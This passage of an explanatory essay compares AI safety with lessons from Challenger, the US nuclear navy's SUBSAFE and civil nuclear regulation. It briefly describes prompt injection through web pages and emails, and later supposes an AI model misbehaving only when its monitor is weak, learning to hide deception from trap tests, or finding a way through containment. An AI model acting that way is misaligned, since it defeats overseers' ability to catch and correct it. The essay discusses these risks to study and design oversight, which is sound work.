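*Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, applies these lessons to AI. It argues that AI developers do not understand their models, just as NASA did not understand the erosion. It also argues that developers face the same pressure to keep moving, and warns that they may keep building larger models and assess the dangers afterwards. The comparison about understanding is a good one, but the Challenger accident is not enough to justify the essay's call for "provably safe" AI designs, since NASA could have avoided the accident by waiting for warmer weather.

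The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, about companies that let AI agents act on text from strangers. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model may follow them. Rehberger says that companies drop human checks because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

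A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers many similar cases. A popular model may handle a million similar conversations in a day. If none of them causes a particular kind of harm, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million, which is strong evidence about ordinary use the next day. But a company has released only dozens of models, each different from the last, so a run of releases without a catastrophe shows little more than the Shuttle's 24 safe flights did. A more capable model is also outside its developer's past experience, much as the cold at Challenger's launch was outside NASA's.

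Rehberger's point is even stronger where attackers are involved. Cold weather is no more likely when more is at stake, but a thief may leave an AI agent alone until it controls a bank account. A year without incidents could therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to attack the agent.

His comparison with Challenger is looser in another respect. NASA began with a clear expectation that gas would not touch the rings, and gradually gave it up. Many companies that rely on AI agents never set a standard, so although they may be careless, they have not normalised a deviation from one.

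### Telling drift from learning

A developer may have good reasons to relax a safety threshold, because first thresholds are often guesses. But it is a sign of drift if the developer makes the change just after a model has crossed the old threshold and defends it mainly by saying that nothing bad has happened so far.

Feynman describes such a case in the Shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule required two test engines each to run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to approve. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, so by definition no engine had failed.

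Feynman accepted that the last change might be safe, because if cracks always grow slowly, inspectors can find them between flights and replace the blades. Three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken, but three engines were too few to be sure. NASA could have justified the change by growing cracks in test blades, measuring how fast they spread, and setting a time limit well below the shortest time a blade took to break.

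An AI company might face a similar choice after deciding not to release any model that scores above a certain limit on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If a new model exceeds the limit and the company raises it because earlier models did no harm, the company is drifting. If it instead runs an experiment and finds that people with the model do no better at realistic laboratory tasks than people without it, it has new evidence that the limit was too strict, especially if it said beforehand what result would make it keep the old limit. The experiment must also match the conditions of use. Thiokol had real evidence that badly damaged rings could seal, but most of it came from tests at room temperature.

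Outsiders can look at whether a company's thresholds ever become stricter, and whether the people who approve changes also have to meet the release date. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* accuses Anthropic of drift. It says the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before training models that required the third, but had not done so by April 2026, almost a year after releasing a third-level model. Missing such a commitment is a warning sign. To show normalisation of deviance, the essay would also need evidence that the company had come to treat the gap as safe because earlier releases had gone well, and it offers none.

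## The US nuclear navy: independent checks on safety

The board that investigated the Columbia accident argued that not every organisation would have drifted as NASA did. It pointed to the US Navy, which had run nuclear reactors at sea for almost fifty years without a reactor accident. The board singled out two Navy programmes: Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear plant, and SUBSAFE, which is meant to stop submarines from flooding or help them recover if they do.

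### One office for every reactor

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer and engineer, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it until 1982. He held authority in both the Navy, which operated the ships, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear research. His office was responsible for each reactor from initial research to disposal. When he retired, President Reagan preserved the arrangement by executive order, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, so colleagues who dislike a decision cannot easily wait for a successor.

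Bowman (2003), Rickover's third successor, told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that about 50 people reported directly to him as director, including his representatives at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers. Ships' captains also reported to him regularly on their reactors. News of a bad weld could therefore reach him without an inspector first having to persuade several layers of managers, some of them responsible for the delivery date. He also received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, a practice Rickover began in 1949.

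When engineers disagreed, they put both sides to the director before he decided. They first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If none did, they asked for more money or time.

Rickover personally chose his headquarters staff and every officer who entered the programme, and Bowman still did so in 2003. New engineers spent their first months on an introductory course, then two weeks at a working training reactor, six months studying nuclear engineering and three weeks at a shipyard. Many stayed for their whole careers, so an engineer who designed a component might be in charge of it years later, when it was wearing out in a ship.

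Naval reactors are simple and rugged, with spare components in key systems. They also regulate themselves to some extent. The cooling water slows the neutrons, which keeps the reaction going. If the reactor gets too hot, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the reaction weakens before anyone has to act.

Naval Reactors only partly separates safety from production. Its director does not command the fleet, whose commanders want ships at sea, but he is responsible for designing and buying reactors as well as for their safety. Bowman told Congress that safety was "mainstreamed", or part of everyone's job rather than the task of a separate department. But he kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that other staff were not "normalizing" threats.

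The arrangement does not guarantee good financial management. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended an independent analysis of why costs and delays had grown at the programme's spent-fuel handling project. By November 2024 officials considered the matter closed, but GAO thought they might have more to do.

By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without an accident. If the chance of an accident had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none over that period would have been less than half a per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 58 per cent. The record therefore shows that accidents are rare, but it is too short to show whether the risk per reactor-year is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

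### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. It was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines. Nobody knows exactly what happened, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction.

Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the work did not delay the ship. They found that 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 were probably substandard, but Thresher went back to sea.

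One or more joints probably failed and let water into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes, so the submarine could not rise against the weight of the incoming water.

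The reactor did not cause the disaster, and shutting a reactor down is normally the safe choice. But a flooding submarine needs power to drive itself towards the surface.

### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. It created SUBSAFE less than two months later and issued the certification rules that December. The programme covers only the structures, systems and components that keep water out or allow a flooding submarine to recover. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Because SUBSAFE's scope is narrow, the Navy can be very strict about everything it covers.

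Certification proceeds roughly as follows.

1. The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the contract to build or overhaul the submarine.
2. Workers record each critical job as they do it, including the materials, welds and test results, and sign that they met the requirements.
3. Reviewers who did not do the work check these records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine.
4. The shipyard and the government office that supervises it both state formally that the work complies.
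5. Auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and its records. In separate audits, they examine whether each shipyard, engineering office and Navy headquarters itself follows the rules.
6. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official in the presence of a technical authority and the SUBSAFE office. Either of them, or the manager, can stop the process until somebody resolves a problem.
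7. If the official approves, the submarine goes to sea for trials, and a second review follows before it may operate without restrictions.

The Navy calls the records "objective quality evidence". If they are missing, it cannot certify the work, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The rule settles in advance that those who say a submarine is safe must prove it. Under SUBSAFE, an engineer can therefore block a submarine's certification by pointing to a missing test record, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail on the night before the Challenger launch.

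The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the requirements. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions, while the SUBSAFE office carries out the audits. The official who gives final approval also runs submarine programmes, so that decision is not independent, and the safeguard is that the other two offices have the power to stop it.

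Certification continues after delivery. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must record the work, retest the system and sign for it. The Navy also inspects critical equipment at set intervals for wear and corrosion.

### Losses before and after

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan told Congress that Scorpion "was not a SUBSAFE certified submarine", and that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. The second claim is less certain, because nobody has established why Scorpion sank. The Navy had therefore never lost a certified submarine, although it had lost Scorpion after the programme began.

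At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those forty years, and the chance of no more than one would have been about 1 in 40,000. But submarines had become safer before SUBSAFE. Only three of the sixteen losses came after the Second World War: Cochino in 1949 after a battery fire, Stickleback in 1958 after a collision, and Thresher. At that lower rate, the chance of no more than one loss rises to about 1 in 100. Only Thresher clearly sank from the kind of fault that SUBSAFE was designed to catch. SUBSAFE very probably helped, since it dealt directly with the bad joints and blocked air pipes, but comparing the number of losses before and after it overstates its effect.

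SUBSAFE also suffered from complacency. In the mid-1980s, after a series of failures in certified components, a group of senior engineers reviewed the whole programme. They found that the complacency had been "fostered by past success" and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. NASA was making similar mistakes at about the same time, but the Navy had started looking for the problem in 1984 without waiting to lose a submarine. It set up the separate safety and audit office in 1985, more than twenty years after the programme began, so the independence that later impressed the Columbia investigators was partly a response to these failings.

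The Navy now trains its submarine staff every year on the loss of the submarine Thresher. They listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. Naval Reactors also teaches a course on the Challenger accident, which more than 5,000 of its people had taken by 2003.

### What the Columbia board told NASA to do

NASA began studying the Navy's methods before Columbia was destroyed. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) appeared six weeks before the accident, and forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center the week Columbia launched.

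The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, and could waive those requirements. The programme also paid for most of NASA's safety staff, who were largely silent during Columbia's last flight. Reviewers had called for independent safety oversight after Challenger in 1986 and again in 1990, 1999 and 2002. The 2002 group suggested giving a safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

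The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the Shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Shuttle managers could not have reclassified foam strikes as a maintenance problem on their own.

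Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, argued that good managers were not enough. He expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 12 to 18 months and did not want safety to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Air Force launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board credited the independent checks with the lower failure rate, but the two groups may also have flown different rockets. Because the board had picked all three models for their good records, it could not tell whether less successful organisations had similar arrangements. The history of SUBSAFE is stronger evidence, since it follows one organisation,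 the Navy, which changed its practices and later noticed that it was failing to keep to them.

### Can an organisation prevent accidents?

The board drew on two theories that disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents no matter who runs them, because they combine two features. Their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Thresher fits this description well, since a leaking pipe led to an electrical fault, then to a reactor shutdown and the loss of propulsion.

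Perrow's theory also implies that extra safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one adds parts and connections that can fail in new ways. He thought the most dangerous technologies should be abandoned.

High-reliability theory came from researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Staff there treated small failures as warnings and kept practising for emergencies. They followed strict procedures in normal times, but in a crisis they let the person who knew most take charge, regardless of rank. The researchers concluded that good design and management can make up for human error.

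Both theories are hard to test. High-reliability researchers chose to study organisations with good records, and Perrow's followers can always answer a long safe record by saying that the accident has not happened yet. The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years are consistent with both views.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both camps for narrow definitions and for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable. An AI agent that faithfully carries out a badly worded instruction is reliable in this sense, but may still delete a company's records.

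The Columbia board drew on both theories. It wanted NASA to believe that accidents were preventable, because managers who thought them inevitable might accept risks they could remove. It also warned NASA not to trust blindly in extra layers of warning systems. Naval Reactors arguably follows both pieces of advice, since it trains its people hard and keeps its reactors simple.

Companies that use AI agents can loosen the coupling too. If an agent can change thousands of files in a minute, a mistake spreads before anyone notices. A developer can require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. This gives people time to step in, but removes some of the speed that made the agent useful.

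### Arnold's case for AI companies

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, applied this research to AI companies in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Arnold, 2022), which he calls rough notes from a shallow study. He suggests that companies could track small failures, audit their own practices and resist oversimplified explanations. He is less sure about letting the person with the most expertise decide, since the best designers of AI systems may not be the people who think most carefully about safety.

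Arnold's main doubt about comparing AI research to running an aircraft carrier is that AI researchers may discover their errors much later. A carrier crew launches aircraft again and again and usually notices a mistake quickly, while AI researchers are trying to build something new. He suspects that designing new aircraft would be a better comparison.

He found some hope in hospitals, which have tried to copy high-reliability organisations. Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, report that serious safety events fell steadily over nine years at Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa. The group introduced daily safety meetings, coaches, staff training and investigations into the causes of errors. In a second essay in 2023, Arnold argued from this case that changing a culture may take about eight years. Since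 some researchers expected AGI sooner, he urged AI companies to start at once.

The eight-year estimate is shaky. Cropper and colleagues had no comparison group, so other improvements in medicine may explain part of the fall. Arnold himself assumed that the group's graph was exaggerated, and noted that the definition of a "serious safety event" depended on a vague standard of care. Other hospitals have reported faster progress. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies, including one of 32 children's hospitals where serious safety events fell by 32 per cent in three years.

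The review also includes a less encouraging study, in which researchers compared 18 US veterans' facilities that adopted high-reliability practices with 121 others. Staff at the 18 reported more incidents and described a better safety culture, but the researchers found no significant difference in serious safety events. More reporting is useful, and serious events may be too rare for a short study to detect a change. Even so, an AI company could improve its staff survey results without becoming safer.

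One commenter on Arnold's first essay thought that most of these practices would not transfer. Checklists work in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well. The commenter expected that if AI companies imported expensive procedures that did not fit their work, the result would be "symbolic ineffectual actions", followed by normalisation of deviance as staff learned to ignore the procedures. The commenter made an exception for a culture in which people can report problems without fear. *Safety culture for AI is important* similarly argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people do not care about safety, though audits and standards help those who do.

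The history of SUBSAFE supports the warning about ritual, but it also shows that a safety programme can recover after its rules become ritual. Staff had grown lax by the 1980s even though they had good reason to believe in the rules, and auditors with real authority corrected them.

### What AI companies could copy now

Some of the Navy's practices need only a decision by the people in charge, but others work because engineers have long understood steel, pipes and welds.

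| Navy practice | What an AI company would need |
|---|---|
| Any of several officials can stop approval | Authority |
| Dissenting views reach the final decision-maker | Authority |
| Restricted use until approval is complete | Authority, and limits that users cannot evade |
| An office without schedule duties grants exceptions | Authority and clear written requirements |
| Signed evidence for every critical part | Parts whose properties engineers can test |
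| Repair one part, then retest that part | A design in which changes stay local |

The Navy used its authority before it had a mature safety culture. After losing Thresher, it limited diving depths at once and had certification rules within nine months, though it changed them 37 times over the next eleven years. An AI company could also act this year by giving its head of safety the power to stop a release, even if Arnold is right that its culture would take much longer to change.

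However, a right to stop work is weaker without clear requirements. A SUBSAFE official can point to a weld that failed its test, whereas an AI safety officer may have only a worrying test result that colleagues can explain away. The company can partly compensate by putting the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, but it would still have to decide what evidence is good enough.

Certifying a model part by part is much harder than certifying a submarine that way. After a pipe repair, the Navy can retest just that pipe because the rest of the submarine has not changed. Further training can alter a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training's purpose, so a developer would have to retest the whole model. The Navy's safety calculations mostly determine whether a design can withstand a specified event, not how likely the event is. AI developers could make similar calculations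 without failure rates, but they would need to know which events to specify.

The systems around the model are a better candidate for certification. SUBSAFE aims to show only that a submarine can keep the water out and get back to the surface, not that nothing on board will fail. An AI developer could draw a similar boundary around the computers that hold the model's weights, the controls on what the model can reach, and the means to shut it down. Engineers know how to test much of this equipment and could record every change to it. Certifying the boundary would not show that the model was well behaved, and a sufficiently capable model might find a way through that the testers had missed.

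Competition is another difficulty. Navy contractors cannot opt out of SUBSAFE because their contracts require it, and the Navy does not compete for customers. An AI company that adopts such a programme voluntarily can drop it when a competitor gets ahead, and researchers who dislike a pause can leave for another company. The private submersible Titan, which imploded in 2023 and killed five people, was not certified. Its operator, OceanGate, never confirmed that the hull was as strong as its design assumed, according to The Safety Mag's *Titan submersible hull strength never validated, TSB finds*. Engineers knew how to test the hull, but nobody with the power to keep Titan in port had required OceanGate to do so.

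## Civil nuclear power: calculating accident risk and separating regulator from promoter

The officials who licensed America's first nuclear power stations worked much as the Navy did. They specified a severe accident, usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and checked that the plant could withstand it. They did not assess how likely the accident was or whether several small faults together might be worse. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, and members of Congress wanted to know how large the risk was.

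### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran American nuclear policy, asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. About sixty people worked on his Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. They analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and published the final version in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power station.

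Rasmussen's team drew two kinds of diagram. One kind, the event tree, starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, such as a melted core inside an intact building. The frequency of that outcome is the frequency of the initial fault multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path.

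A fault tree starts from the failure of one safeguard, such as the emergency water supply, and traces it back to the parts and people that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities. If all of them have to happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

American power reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years by then, without a serious accident. But their pumps and valves had failed many times, as had similar parts in other industries, so the team could use these small failures to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody had seen. NASA's managers had done no such work for the Shuttle estimate that Feynman criticised.

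Many of the failure rates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The team gave each one a range, and a computer repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and the upper estimate was about one in 3,300. Most melts would release little radiation. According to the study's summary, an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people would happen among a hundred reactors roughly once in a million years, about as often as meteorites would kill that many.

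### Pumps that fail together

Suppose a fault needing emergency cooling occurs once in ten years, and either of two pumps can supply the water. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 of every 10,000 faults, which is once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The shared failures occur in 0.05 × 0.01 of faults, and the remaining failures can still coincide by chance:

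0.0005 + (0.0095 × 0.0095) ≈ 0.00059

Both pumps now fail in about 6 of every 10,000 faults, roughly six times as often as before. Most of that risk comes from the shared causes, so a third pump of the same kind would hardly help.

| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail, per fault | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years |
| Two alike, 5% of failures shared | 5.9 in 10,000 | 17,000 years |
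| Three alike, 5% of failures shared by all | 5.0 in 10,000 | 20,000 years |
| Two alike, plus one of another design that fails independently | 5.9 in 1,000,000 | 1.7 million years |

The 5 per cent is the hard figure to estimate. Rasmussen's team often lacked data on failures with a shared cause, so they calculated the probability of joint failure assuming complete independence, then assuming complete dependence, and took the geometric mean. For these pumps that gives 1 in 1,000, which is a reasonable guess but is not based on how pumps fail.

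In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. Cables for several supposedly separate safety systems ran through the same space. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor, and its operators used a pump meant for another purpose to keep the core covered with water.

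### What the critics found

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis's group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it found that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty, because the team had too little data on some failures and had handled common-cause failures poorly. The group could not say whether the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low.

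Critics also attacked the summary because its comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Radiation would cause far more deaths from cancer over the following decades. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

Like the Castle Bravo calculation, an event tree can also mislead because its authors left something out.

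### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

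Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. One gauge wrongly indicated that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, which had started automatically and was working. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

In some ways the Three Mile Island accident supported Rasmussen's method. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in the largest pipes, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident involved a small leak that human error made worse. The NRC began to use probabilistic assessment much more afterwards.

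The accident also exposed a weakness in risk analysis, which could account for an operator who forgets to open a valve much more easily than for one who misunderstands what is happening and switches off a working safeguard. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that cutting back the water in this way could uncover a core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

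American plants had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 per cent if WASH-1400's central estimate was correct, and about 13 per cent at its upper estimate. One accident is not enough evidence to tell which estimate was closer. Worldwide, five large power reactors have now had severe core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five melted at Fukushima in 2011, after a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup power supplies at once.

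### The agency that sold and policed reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the AEC stopped having its regulatory staff report to the general manager, who ran its development work. But both staffs still answered to the same commissioners, whose success depended on getting reactors built.

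The AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power affected what the public learned. In 1965, scientists updating an official study of the worst possible reactor accident found that it could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the work, which became public only in 1973. The estimate left out how unlikely such an accident was, so the AEC had some reason to think people would misread it. An agency with no industry to promote could have published the estimate and explained this limitation.

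Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new energy research agency took over development. The oil crisis was a large part of the reason, since the government wanted one agency for all energy research.

The split did not change attitudes immediately. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC had kept some of the old promotional outlook. The same problem appeared at Davis-Besse in late 2001, when NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

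### Why utilities inspected one another

In December 1979 the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. INPO sends a team to evaluate each plant about every two years, and the team includes staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare with the others.

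Embarrassment in front of other executives was one reason to comply. The political scientist Joseph Rees described others in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that a second accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also required every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident's damage exceeded the plant's own insurance, now up to about $160 million per reactor. And the mutual company that insures the plants against damage considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

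INPO still needed a regulator to back it. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, one of the plants in Rasmussen's study, but little changed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the managers' recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The average American reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, and utilities had their own financial reasons to keep reactors running.

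### The charge that regulation stopped the industry

Critics of the NRC say it made nuclear power too expensive to build. After Three Mile Island, the agency changed its requirements for plants already under construction, and builders had to tear out and replace finished work while paying interest on their loans. They point out that the first reactor the NRC licensed from the initial application onward did not begin operating until 2023. Meanwhile, utilities burned more coal, and its smoke kills people every year even when plants operate normally.

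Regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Orders for new reactors collapsed after 1974, well before the accident, because electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Poor construction management also raised costs. But the critics have a good point about regulators' incentives. People blame a regulator for an accident but rarely for the harm caused by not building a plant. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months.

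This is an argument for settling AI rules before developers commit their money. Training a model takes months, while building a reactor can take a decade, so a rule change halfway through would waste less. But a late rule could still strand an expensive data centre.

### Estimating AI risk without failure records

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* compares AI companies with the oil industry, where its author used to assess risks. Industrial engineers usually have years of failure records and detailed models of how one failure leads to another. The author writes that frontier AI labs instead have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A benchmark score is therefore closer to a pump's maximum flow than to its failure rate.

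AI developers can produce some failure data of their own. In a hypothetical example, a company finds in tests that its agent attempts something seriously harmful in 1 task in 10,000. A monitoring program misses 1 in 100 of these attempts, and human reviewers miss 1 in 10 of those that the program missed. If these figures hold in real use, a harmful attempt gets past both checks in 1 task in 10 million, or about once every ten days at a million tasks a day. If reviewers instead miss half of the attempts that the program missed, because those attempts also tend to be harder for people to spot, one gets past both checks about every two days.

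The calculation is useful even if the numbers are rough, because it identifies what to measure next. But the company cannot estimate the chance of harm by multiplying average rates if a model, unlike a pump, can detect when its monitor is weak and misbehaves only then. The company has to work out what the model could do if it picked the worst moment, and design for that.

MIRI's engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which can be noticed in normal operation, from hidden ones. The closed valves at Three Mile Island were a hidden failure because nobody would notice them until the backup pumps were needed. AI developers sometimes set traps to test whether a model will deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to hide deception better, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

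Industrial plant operators find hidden failures in backup equipment by running it on a schedule. An AI company can test its monitoring the same way, by regularly inserting harmful actions of its own and counting how many the monitor catches. This tests the monitor against known kinds of harmful action but provides much less information about the model's aims.

The engineer writes that companies in mature industries tell decision-makers how large the risk is before and after their precautions. He knew of no leading AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. He places the risk from AI far above what an oil company would tolerate, based on a survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. That figure covers a whole field over many years and comes from opinion rather than failure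 rates, so it is hard to place on a chart designed for one plant in one year. His request for a published estimate is reasonable even if the survey is far too pessimistic.

### Safety cases

A company can write a safety case instead of estimating the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts. A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. British nuclear regulators have long required safety cases, and Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

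In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument for AI safety cases. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test but gets weaker as models improve, and nobody yet has good evidence for the argument from trust. The argument from control most closely resembles nuclear practice because it concerns barriers that engineers can attack and repair.

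Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. The official review found that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because it had flown for decades. They declared the work finished with about 40 per cent of the identified hazards still open. An AI company could make the same mistake if it started writing its safety case after announcing a release date.

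Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, argues that AI companies should have to provide evidence of safety before they build their most powerful systems, as companies in other high-risk industries do. He objects that the companies' voluntary policies let development continue until testers show that a model is dangerous, and that the tests would need complete lists of dangerous abilities and scenarios, which nobody has.

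Miotti's argument about the burden of proof is strong, and the events of the night before the Challenger launch support it. But nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so a strict version of his rule would in effect ban the largest models. He accepts something close to such a ban, since he also proposes a worldwide limit on computing power, above which only an international laboratory could work. A government that wanted development to continue would have to accept weaker evidence, such as proof that the controls work, and say so openly.

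### Would peer inspection work for AI companies?

AI companies share one of the utilities' incentives, because a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. Incidents in the summer of 2026 have already had some of that effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited these incidents in a September letter from a coalition of organisations, which asked the Senate to let government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards.

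AI companies mostly lack the utilities' other incentives. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could admit inspectors from other utilities without exposing secrets to a competitor. AI companies sell to the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident, and no mutual insurer bases their premiums on inspection grades.

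Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would give each company a stronger reason to be careful. Congress would have to make companies share the cost of very large accidents, as nuclear operators do, to give them a reason to inspect each other.

### Three bills and the Commerce Department

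By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

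| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Binding safety standards, and power to block release |

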